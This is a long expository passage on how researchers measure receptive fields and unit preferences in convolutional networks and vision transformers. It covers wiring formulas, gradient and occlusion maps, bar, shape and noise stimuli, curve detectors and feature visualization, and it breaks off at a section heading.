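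Network researchers, like physiologists, use "receptive field" both for a region and for the pattern a unit prefers, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. The region itself can mean all the pixels with a path to the unit, the pixels that alter the unit's output when changed slightly, or the pixels that alter it when covered.

### The limit set by the wiring

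The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel with a path to the unit, whatever the weights along that path. Its width depends on two properties of each layer: the width k of the filter and the stride s, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Let R(l) be the width in pixels of the field of a unit in layer l, and J(l) the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring units in that layer. For the image itself, R and J are both 1. For each layer after that,

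R(l) = R(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) J(l−1)

J(l) = J(l−1) s(l)

The first formula holds because a filter of width k covers k neighbouring units in the layer below. One of them contributes a field of width R(l−1), and each of the others extends it by J(l−1) pixels. The same formulas apply to pooling layers, with k as the width of the pooling window. Rectification acts on one unit at a time, so it changes neither R nor J.

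For AlexNet, the calculation runs as follows:

| Layer | Width k | Stride s | Field R (pixels) | Spacing J (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
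| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the same sizes for a nearly identical network with an input 227 pixels wide. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer therefore has paths from a square covering about half the image. Most of the growth in field size across layers comes from the strides. The filters in the third layer are only three units wide, but they add 32 pixels to the field because neighbouring units below them are 16 pixels apart. Small design changes also affect field size. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives 11, 47, 87, 119 and 151 pixels for a version of AlexNet, which are the sizes the formula would produce if the pooling windows were two units wide instead of three.

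In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) extended the calculation to networks with several routes from the image to a unit. If all the routes centre on the same pixels, the widest route sets the size of the field. They found that the fields of final-layer units grew from 195 pixels across in AlexNet to 483 and 3,039 in two later and deeper networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The fields in these two networks are usually larger than the input image, so the theoretical field excludes no pixels for these units.

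The simple picture of a filled square has some exceptions. Near the border, part of the field falls on padding, the artificial values that many networks add around the image. If a layer's stride is larger than its filter, the field has gaps. During training, batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activity, uses averages over a whole layer, so every pixel can affect every unit. After training, the network uses stored values instead, so again only pixels inside a unit's field can affect it.

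The names can also be misleading. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "effective receptive field" for what most researchers call the theoretical field, and Fu calls the same field the maximum receptive field.

### Measuring influence with gradients

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible effect on a unit. They measured the effect by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the unit's output y changes with a pixel's value x. Backpropagation, normally used in training to compute how each weight affects a network's error, can compute this derivative for every pixel in a single backward pass. The researcher sets the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and 0 at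 all others in its layer, then propagates it back to the image.

The result is usually largest in the middle of the theoretical field, because central pixels have more paths to the unit. Take a single row of pixels and three layers with filters three units wide and a stride of one. The theoretical field is seven pixels wide. The pixel at the far left can reach the unit only by being at the left end of the filter in every layer, which is one path. From left to right, the numbers of paths are

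1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one. With ten layers, the central pixel of a row has 8,953 paths and the pixel at each end still has one.

If all the weights are equal, the derivative is proportional to the number of paths. Each path amounts to a series of small steps, to the left, to the right or straight ahead, and most series of this kind end near where they started. By the central limit theorem, the counts approach a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve as the number of layers n grows. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the same process as diffusion, in which each layer spreads a pixel's intensity over its neighbours. The standard deviation of the curve, in pixels, is

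√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With ten layers of three-wide filters, the standard deviation is about 2.6 pixels. The range within two standard deviations of the centre is then about 10 pixels wide, roughly half the theoretical field of 21. With forty layers, the range is about 21 pixels wide, about a quarter of the theoretical field of 81. The share falls because the effective field grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the depth.

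This derivation ignores rectification and assumes that weights have a similar spread in every layer. For random weights that average zero, the derivative also averages zero, but its variance follows the same bell shape. Luo and colleagues tested the prediction on untrained networks, counting a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeded about 4.6 per cent of the central pixel's. The effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power −0.43.

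Training changes the effective field without changing which units are connected. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network whose layers add their output to their input, to label each part of a street scene. The theoretical field of its top units was 505 pixels wide. Training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150. A second ResNet, which classified images 32 pixels wide, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. The path-counting argument therefore explains why influence concentrates near the centre, but cannot give the size of the field in a trained network.

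### Why the gradient map changes with the image

In a network without rectification or max pooling, the derivative would depend only on the weights, so it would be the same for every image. Rectification makes it depend on the image as well, because a unit held at zero does not pass on small changes in its input. A path therefore contributes to the derivative only if every rectified unit along it is active. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes on only the largest value in each window.

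A small example shows the consequence. Suppose a unit's output depends on three pixels:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₃ − x₂)

If the pixels have the values 5, 3 and 1, only the first term is active. The derivatives are 1, −1 and 0, so the third pixel appears to have no influence. If the values are 1, 3 and 5, only the second term is active and the derivatives are 0, −1 and 1. The weights are the same in both cases, but the map now shows influence from the third pixel instead of the first. If both terms are negative, small changes to the pixels leave the unit's output at zero, so the map is blank.

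Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many images. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) sets negative gradients to zero and adds up the rest over a large set of images, which gives a smooth, clean map. This map describes the network's typical behaviour, but it can be wrong for a particular image. Discarding negative gradients also leaves out any pixel whose brightening only ever lowers the response. Fu's reference maps have a similar limitation because they use guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive contributions. A map of this kind would omit the inhibitory regions that Hubel and Wiesel charted.

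### Covering parts of the image

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. In the example above, the derivative with respect to the third pixel is zero when the values are 5, 3 and 1, but raising that pixel from 1 to 6 increases the output from 2 to 5. To find such an effect, a researcher has to change part of the image substantially and run the network again.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* with two networks that had the same AlexNet design. Places-CNN had been trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and ImageNet-CNN to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories of object.

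In "Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs", Zhou et al. selected the images that activated a given unit most strongly from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, with the spots three pixels apart. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed from its value for the original image. This gave a map for each image, in which a large change meant that the covered spot affected the unit. They then shifted the maps so that the position of the unit's strongest response was in the middle, and averaged them.

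The measured fields were smaller than the theoretical ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth:

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet-CNN, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
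| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the last of these layers, the measured field was just over a third as wide as the theoretical field and covered about 14 per cent of its area. The averages for the two networks are almost the same even though they learned different tasks, which suggests that their shared design largely determines the typical size. Field sizes still varied among units that shared this design, with a spread of about 20 pixels in the last layer.

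A covering patch 11 pixels wide blurs the maps for the first pooling layer, because it is more than half as wide as the fields there. The patch also adds edges and colours that the unit may respond to. If either of two places is enough to drive the unit, covering one at a time may show little effect. Because Zhou and colleagues used only the images that excited a unit most, their maps describe the unit when it is strongly active.

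Long and colleagues also found that influence is concentrated near the centre of the theoretical field, using the activity of all the channels at one position together. They divided an image into patches 16 pixels wide and replaced each with the patch that produced the most similar network activity, or an average of several such patches, from a database of at least a million. The replacements showed a bicycle's tyres and a cat's eyes and nose in the right places. If the activity had reflected the whole theoretical field evenly, each replacement could have shown something from anywhere in a region at least 99 pixels wide.

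### Vision transformers

Attention links every patch to every other, so a unit's theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first attention layer on. Only measurement can show whether distant patches noticeably affect the unit.

Many studies measure attention distance. Researchers call each of the attention operations in a layer a head. If dᵢⱼ is the distance in the image between patches i and j, a head's attention distance for patch i is the average of these distances, weighted by attention:

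Dᵢ = aᵢ₁dᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂dᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₙdᵢₙ

A patch's attention distance is the average distance from it to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A patch that gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch 100 pixels away has an attention distance of 50 pixels. Researchers average this distance over all patches and many images. A head that spread its attention evenly over an image 224 pixels wide would average about 117 pixels.

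*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, proposed attention distance, the average distance across the image over which a head gathers information, as the counterpart of receptive field size in convolutional networks. Some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, others stayed close to their own patch, and the distances generally increased with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found the same mixture in the two lowest layers and only global heads in the two highest, using averages across 5,000 images. Those models had learned from about 300 million images. The larger models trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million, did not develop local heads in their early layers and performed much worse. These transformers had to learn to work locally,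 unlike convolutional networks, which have local filters from the start.

Raghu and colleagues also measured effective fields with gradients, using the token at the centre of the image and averaging over all channels and 32 images. In ResNets the fields were small and grew gradually with depth. In vision transformers they were already larger in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through the network. The central patch kept a strong influence because each layer adds its result to the existing token instead of replacing it. The patch had far less influence on an attention layer's output before this addition. Because the maps average over all channels at a position, they may hide differences between the units there.

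*Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) also reports that a unit's own patch dominates its map, with partial use of other patches. A large pretrained model had a wider field than a smaller one, but untrained models of the same two sizes did not differ, so the extra width came from training rather than from size alone.

More recent measurements show that attention can be most local near the middle of a network rather than at the start. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer vision transformers on ImageNet without labels. They trained some with DINOv3, a 2025 method in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself, and others with masked autoencoding, in which a network reconstructs hidden parts of an image. In the standard DINOv3 model, attention distance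 was shortest around layer 11 and then increased.

They also trained models that started with four layers and grew to 24 by copying existing layers during training. The finished models had the same architecture as the standard ones, but their attention distances varied differently from layer to layer. In the grown DINOv3 models, attention was most local around layers 3 to 6. In the grown masked autoencoders, distances rose and fell in a cycle of four layers, matching the number of layers added at each stage, and the cycle persisted through much longer training. Two transformers with the same architecture can therefore gather information over quite different distances at the same depth, depending on how they were trained.

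Attention distance is an incomplete measure of influence. A token may receive a large attention weight but carry a value that hardly changes the result. A head may also have a long average distance because every patch attends to the same few places. To detect the second case, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues separately measured how much the attended places depend on which patch is attending. In the grown masked autoencoders, this dependence was weak in the layers with the longest attention distances.

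Local steps can also add up over several layers, as they do in convolutional networks. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the heads of video transformers by attention distance, kept either the more local half or the more global half, and measured how far a disturbance at one position spread. In early layers, the effects on distant positions were stronger with the global heads. Deeper in the network, the effects with the local heads gradually overtook those with the global heads, although each local head covered only a short distance per layer.

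## Mapping units with bars, shapes and curves

Gradients and occlusion show which pixels affect a unit, but reveal little about the pattern it responds to. To find the pattern, researchers have tested networks with stimuli that physiologists show animals, such as spots, bars and gratings. In a network, they can also check the result against the weights or against the unit's responses to tens of thousands of photographs.

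### Spots in small networks

*An Investigation of Trained Neural Networks from a Neurophysiological Perspective* describes an early test of the method. The researchers trained networks to respond selectively to computer-generated bars and edges. Each network had a layer of hidden units between its input and output. The researchers mapped the units both from their connection weights and from their responses to spots.

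The two maps were directly related for the hidden units, but the spot maps of the output units matched neither the weights from the hidden units nor a qualitative analysis of the network. The researchers attributed part of the discrepancy to the output function used in training.

A hidden unit receives the image directly, so a spot on one pixel changes its sum by an amount proportional to that pixel's weight. An output unit receives only the hidden units' outputs. Suppose each hidden unit outputs zero until a bar covers at least three of its pixels. Then no single spot affects the output unit, so its spot map is blank, even though a whole bar drives it strongly. Hubel and Wiesel had the same difficulty mapping complex cells with spots.

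### Bars in three image networks

Fu tested bar mapping on a much larger scale, in AlexNet, VGG16 (16 layers with small filters) and ResNet18 (18 layers).

The stimuli were 33,984 black or white bars in four lengths, three thicknesses and eight orientations, and their positions covered the unit's whole theoretical receptive field. The lengths ranged from about a tenth of the field's width to three quarters of it. In AlexNet's second layer, where the field is 51 pixels wide, that is about 5 to 38 pixels.

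To build a map, Fu ranked the bars by the unit's response and kept those that evoked more than half the maximum. Fu then redrew each remaining bar in white on a field of zeros, whatever its original colour, and added the drawings together:

M = R₁B₁ + R₂B₂ + … + RₙBₙ

Here Bᵢ is the drawing of bar i and Rᵢ is the response to it. Maps contained hundreds of bars on average, but a map was blank if no bar produced a positive response. Fu made a second map in the same way from the bars that suppressed the unit most.

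The procedure assumes that the unit adds up its input linearly. It also counts the whole bar when only one end may have affected the unit, which tends to make the field look larger than it is. Fu considered this acceptable because the map only had to outline the field. The cut-off of 0.5 came from trials in AlexNet, where values between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best match to the reference maps, so the comparison slightly favours the bars.

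For the reference maps, Fu searched 50,000 photographs for the 100 patches that excited each unit most. Fu used guided backpropagation to trace the unit's response to each patch back to the pixels, then averaged the results. The 100 patches that suppressed the unit most were used in the same way to map suppression. As a check, Fu made occlusion maps from the same patches, which correlated almost perfectly with the sum of the two reference maps.

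That is good evidence that the gradient method did not distort the maps, but weaker evidence that the maps hold for other images, because both methods used the same patches. Fu found that correlation overstates the similarity of maps whose values are mostly close to zero.

Bars mapped units in AlexNet's second layer fairly well. Fu fitted a bell-shaped surface to each map to find its centre. For the 151 of 192 units where the surface fitted both the bar map and the reference map well, the horizontal positions of the two centres correlated at 0.81. For the suppressive maps, the correlation was 0.56. In layers three to five, the correlation was much lower and the maps overlapped less.

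Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect. In the deeper layers, most reference maps were centred near the middle of the theoretical field, which left little variation for the bar maps to match. But the centres of the bar maps were widely scattered, so guessing the middle of the field every time would probably have been more accurate.

Agreement also declined with depth in VGG16, but the trend in ResNet18 was irregular. Overlap peaked at the sixth convolutional layer instead of the second, and the correlation between centres rose and fell from layer to layer. Fu suspected the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but the cause remains unclear. Most of the last few layers in ResNet18 also have theoretical fields larger than the image, which makes their maps hard to interpret.

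Colour explains some of the failures. Unit 50 in AlexNet's third layer responds to a magenta spot near the middle of its field, as its reference map and top five photographs show, but black and white bars placed the field on the right-hand side. Fu then showed the networks 135,936 bars in eight colours, including black and white, on a neutral grey background. The new map of this unit, made mainly from magenta bars, put the field in the right place but made it look too small. Across all units, overlap still declined with depth in AlexNet and VGG16. A unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black and white bars could map it.

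A more general problem is that bars drive these units weakly. No unit that Fu tested in AlexNet responded more strongly to any bar, coloured or not, than to its best photograph. The best black or white bar usually evoked less than half the average response to the top ten photographs. The comparison is uneven, because a channel applies its filter at many positions in each photograph, which gives photographs many more chances to evoke a strong response. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, counted about 36 million patches in 50,000 photographs for AlexNet's second layer. Even so, weak responses are a poor basis for a map, because they may show only where a bar happened to contain a fragment of what the unit prefers.

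Fu also tried circular patches of grating and a set of shapes from experiments on monkeys. The resulting maps mostly showed the outlines of the stimuli, and Fu judged them unusable. Those shapes are better suited to finding which stimuli a unit responds to most strongly once the position of its receptive field is known.

### Shapes from monkey experiments

Many cells in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's pathway for recognising objects, respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for the same kind of response in AlexNet. They showed it 51 simple closed shapes that physiologists had used to study V4, each in up to eight rotations, for 362 stimuli in all. The shapes were white on black, and the largest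 was 32 pixels wide. Units in a channel share a filter, so they needed to test only the central one, which left 22,096 units to examine.

They fitted each unit's responses with a model previously used for V4. The model gives every point on a shape's outline a score that depends on its curvature c and its angle a as seen from the centre of the shape:

g(c, a) = exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s²) × exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2t²)

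The score is highest at the preferred curvature c₀ and angle a₀, and the widths s and t determine how quickly it falls on either side. The model predicts a strong response to a shape whose outline includes a high-scoring point.

The best fit for unit 113 in the second layer was a sharp point at the upper left, with an angular width t of 23 degrees. Turning such a point by 45 degrees, one step in the stimulus set, lowers its score to about 15 per cent. The model's predictions correlated with the unit's responses at 0.78, and the eight shapes that it responded to most strongly all had a point at the upper left.

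Many other units also fitted well. The model's flexibility does not explain this, because the fits collapsed when Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes. The network's architecture alone does not explain it either, because in an untrained copy of AlexNet only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the top of the trained network's range.

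In a comparison with 109 V4 neurons, typical units from the second layer on fitted the model slightly better than the typical neuron did. But a neuron's response to the same shape varies from trial to trial, which lowers its correlation with the model, while a unit's response does not vary. After a correction for this variability, the typical V4 neuron fitted better than the typical unit in any layer.

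Pospisil and colleagues also tested whether single units could predict the V4 cells' responses directly. The curvature model did better for 56 cells and the best AlexNet unit did better for 53. Only 21 of the differences were statistically significant, and these were split almost evenly between the two. Some units therefore describe V4 cells about as well as the model that physiologists devised for them, at least for these shapes.

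A V4 cell usually keeps its preferences when the shapes move within its receptive field, but unit 113 did not. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left of centre, well inside its field, the unit's overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but the pattern of responses had almost no correlation with the pattern at the centre. The description "responds to a sharp point at the upper left" was therefore wrong at that position. This was typical of the second layer. Only the deepest four layers kept their preferences as well as the V4 cells or better.

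Training must have produced much of the position invariance reported in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, because an untrained copy of AlexNet with the same architecture had far less. The paper's reviewers objected that the invariance is unsurprising, since convolutional networks are designed to have it. But convolution guarantees only that when a shape moves, the response moves to another unit in the same channel. A single unit can still have different preferences in different parts of its field.

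Pospisil and colleagues also used photographs to test the ten units in each layer that behaved most like V4 cells, finding the image patches that excited them most. The curvature model had predicted unit 113's responses to the shapes quite well but misidentified what the unit detects. The patches showed that it responds to lines at one tilt, whether or not they belong to an object's outline. It had responded strongly to shapes with a point at the upper left because those shapes have long edges at that tilt.

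In the third to fifth layers, the photographs agreed better with the model. One unit responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last layers, the photographs that drove a unit most strongly shared texture and background as well as shape. In the second to fourth layers, the best photograph drove the selected units about twice as strongly as the best shape did, and in the final layer it drove them more than eight times as strongly.

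Simple stimuli can occasionally evoke stronger responses than photographs. Two fourth-layer units selective for bright circles responded more strongly to a large white circle than to any of 50,000 photographs. Across the convolutional layers, the shapes evoked about as wide a range of responses as 362 randomly chosen photographs. This is consistent with Fu's result, because Fu compared bars with the best photographs for each unit, not average ones.

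### What a chosen set of stimuli can show

Bars, gratings and the V4 shapes are parametric stimuli, in which a few numbers, such as length and tilt, determine the whole image. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2015) contrasts them with stimuli in which every pixel can vary independently. A colour image 227 pixels square contains 154,587 numbers, and a set of gratings covers a tiny fraction of their possible combinations.

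Parametric stimuli give strong evidence about the few dimensions they vary. If only the tilt of a bar changes, any change in the response is due to the tilt. Photographs of dogs' paws differ from other photographs in colour, texture and outline, so a different response to them could be due to any of these. Parametric stimuli can also be used with both brains and networks, which made the comparison with V4 possible.

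The main weakness of these stimulus sets is that they cannot reveal a preference for something they leave out. Entezari and Bair found a clear example when they showed AlexNet the 362 shapes at seven levels of blur. Of the 256 units in the second layer, 28 met a loose criterion for preferring blurred shapes and seven met a strict one. The researchers then looked at the photographs that drove each unit most strongly. By their subjective judgement, 36 units responded mainly to a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one, such as the edge of an in-focus object against a distant background. Most of these units would be easy to miss with uniformly blurred shapes, because blurring the whole shape strengthens the response on one side of the receptive field and weakens it on the other.

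Averaging can hide preferences even within the chosen dimensions. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines networks trained to predict activity in mouse V1, first averages responses over all stripe widths and positions to find each unit's preferred orientation, then measures its preferred stripe width at that orientation only. This saves time and works well if the preferences are independent. But suppose a unit responds equally to fine vertical stripes and coarse horizontal ones, and to no others. The procedure would pick one orientation and describe only half of what the unit responds to.

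Units in networks commonly have tuning curves with several peaks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared how units in convolutional networks and cells in a late stage of the monkey's visual pathway respond to rotated objects. The cells' curves often had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, while the units' curves typically had several, so reporting one preferred orientation for such a unit would be misleading.

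Orientation, the property that bars and gratings test, may also be the wrong one to measure in a deep layer. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports that single units in the later layers of VGG16 carry less information about orientation than those in early layers, and less than those in an untrained network.

Researchers have also used gratings to test vision transformers. *IRIS* (2026) describes a set of gratings with 36 orientations, four stripe positions and five stripe widths, all at full contrast. Fixing the contrast keeps the set small, but the results don't show whether a unit's tuning is the same when the stripes are faint.

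### Noise images

With reverse correlation, the experimenter does not have to choose a shape in advance. The experimenter shows the unit many images of random noise and averages them, weighting each by the response it evoked. *V1T* (2023) describes this for a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained to predict the responses of cells in mouse V1. The researchers used 500,000 noise images and fitted a bell-shaped surface to each average to find the field's position and size, although some fits were poor.

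It is easy to see why this works for a simple unit. Suppose the noise in each pixel has an average of zero and a variance of v, independently of the other pixels, and the unit computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The average of y times xᵢ is then v times wᵢ, because the products of xᵢ with the other pixels average out to zero. The average of the noise images, each weighted by y, is therefore a picture of the weights.

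The method fails for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, such as a complex cell that responds to both light and dark bars. An example is y = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)². Every noise image has an equally likely negative that evokes the same response, so the weighted average is zero everywhere. Averaging the products of pairs of pixels, xᵢxⱼ, weighted by the response, recovers the pattern. With Gaussian noise, the resulting matrix has one eigenvalue three times as large as all the others, and its eigenvector is proportional to w.

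*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied this covariance method to network units modelled on complex cells, using 500,000 random colour images ten pixels wide. Each of the four example units had several excitatory patterns, which a single averaged map could not have represented. Each unit's patterns generally shared an orientation but differed in stripe position and width.

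*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) reports a larger test on VGG16. The researchers measured each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width with gratings, and its preferred image category with photographs. They then estimated the receptive fields of all the convolutional units, using both a weighted average and a weighted covariance. In the middle of the network, from the fifth to the tenth convolutional layer, the covariance method recovered fields that predicted the units' preferences. Fu's bar maps did poorly in much of VGG16, but Fu tested whether the maps found the right place, not whether they predicted preferences.

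The covariance method needs far more noise images to give a reliable estimate for larger fields. A colour patch ten pixels wide has 300 numbers and about 45,000 different pairs of numbers, while a patch 100 pixels wide has 30,000 numbers and about 450 million pairs. Random noise also almost never contains anything like a dog's paw, so a unit that requires a paw may hardly respond at all.

### Curve detectors

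The most thoroughly described group of units in an image network is a set of ten channels in InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that these channels detect curves, each at its own orientation. They claimed that the channels respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them, and that they respond to a wide range of curves, whatever the colour or texture. They also claimed that the channels have no important second function and together cover all orientations.

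The team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Each channel responded most strongly to curves near one orientation, across a wide range of radii. The best drawings raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

The researchers also tested angles, in case the channels responded to any shape with the right tilt. An angle evoked some response if one of its arms lined up with part of the preferred curve, and a stronger response if the whole angle resembled the curve. The response increased as they gradually rounded off the corner. The angles were a good use of parametric stimuli because they were chosen to separate two explanations that curves alone could not.

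In a related test, the team rotated photographs of curves and found that one channel's response faded as the next one's grew. The tuning curves were roughly bell-shaped, with peaks spread across the full circle of orientations.

For channel 379, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Almost all the patches with strong activations were curves. But the channel was active for only 11 per cent of patches, usually weakly, and most of the patches labelled as curves would fall among the weak or inactive cases. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to how rarely clear curves occur.

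They therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the channel's total activation. The team considered this figure conservative, because they often found faint curves when they looked more closely at patches Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. After hours of looking at curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell which faint curves were real. There is strong evidence that high activation means a curve is present, but the evidence is less complete for weak activation, which is far more common.

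Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawn shapes sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve can look smooth despite these jumps if the researcher spaces the stimuli too far apart or averages over the jumps.

Artificial curves can also mislead when used alone. Channel 406 in the next layer responded to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it detected the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such descriptions involve judgement.

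### Reading the weights

Response measurements always depend on which images the researcher used, but the researcher can check them against the weights, which are the same for every image. For any one image, multiplying each activation in the layer below by its weight gives its exact contribution to a curve detector's value before rectification.

The weights also show how the detector is built. The weights from one lower channel to one higher channel form a small grid, with an entry for each position. Suppose each lower channel detects edges at a different tilt. If each channel's grid is positive only where a particular curve would have that tilt, the higher channel combines the edges into that curve. An error in describing the lower channels would carry over to this interpretation.

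In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from lines and edges. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same scheme. For artificial curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-made detectors responded much like the trained ones. This shows that the scheme is enough to produce the tuning curves. The trained detectors may still respond to photographs in ways the hand-made ones do not.

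The group had argued in *Zoom In* (2020), the introduction to the series, that the weights of a network contain understandable algorithms. A summary of the essay, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists further evidence from later layers, where channels for shapes that include curves, such as circles, take input from the curve detectors. The case for the ten curve detectors, which took the team months to build, is unusually strong because measurements of responses, incoming weights and outgoing connections all support the same description.

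### Curves missing from the single-channel maps

The ten channels did not cover all orientations evenly. A plot of their tuning curves had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that "double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations in combinations of channels, using sparse autoencoders. These learn to break a layer's activity into a sum of a few patterns spread across channels, called features. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of artificial curves. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations, so the layer represented curves that a search of one channel at a time had missed.

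One double curve channel, number 359, separated mainly into three features. Two were single curve detectors with different orientations, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but Gorton presented these results as examples and did not systematically test how common they are.

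The first autoencoder for this layer covered only the channels with filters five units wide, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. Gorton later trained another on the whole layer. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the five-wide channels, but even the most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Many other features were spread more widely across the layer.

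## What a unit's favourite images show and leave out

Bars and simple shapes drive most units in deep layers only weakly, so researchers usually describe these units by the images that drive them most strongly. They find these images in a large collection of photographs or synthesise them by optimisation. People can use the images to predict some of a unit's behaviour, but the predictions get much worse for images that drive the unit a little less strongly.

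### Finding and making the strongest images

To find a unit's top images, a researcher runs a set of photographs through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation and keeps the top few, often nine. A convolutional channel produces a grid of activations for each photograph, which the researcher must reduce to one number before sorting. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) notes that this number is usually the maximum or the average. The maximum can favour a photograph with one small matching patch, while the average favours a texture that fills the picture.

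Feature visualization makes a new image instead. The usual starting point is random noise. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes with each pixel, and the researcher moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation. Repeating this many times is called gradient ascent. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The aim is to find the image x that maximises

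a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, or the average activation of a whole channel. R(x) is a penalty for unwanted properties, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without regularisation, such as this penalty, the image usually looks like noise even though it activates the unit strongly, because many faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can raise the activation. Researchers also shift and rotate the image at random between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement. If they want several images for the same unit, they can add a term that rewards differences between them. These techniques make the images easier to interpret, but the images then partly reflect the researcher's choices as well as what activates the unit.

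The main argument for synthetic images is that photographs show the feature that drives a unit alongside others that don't. A dog's eyes nearly always appear in a dog's face, so the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not reveal whether it responds to the eyes or the face. An image optimised to activate the unit can in principle show the eyes alone.

Neither method shows how the unit behaves below its peak, and sometimes even the peak is misleading. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt repeat Huszár's example of a unit that detects random noise. If the unit's output measures how probable an image is as Gaussian noise, the image with the highest output is a plain grey square, because every pixel has its most likely value, even though real noise almost always looks like television static.

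### Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

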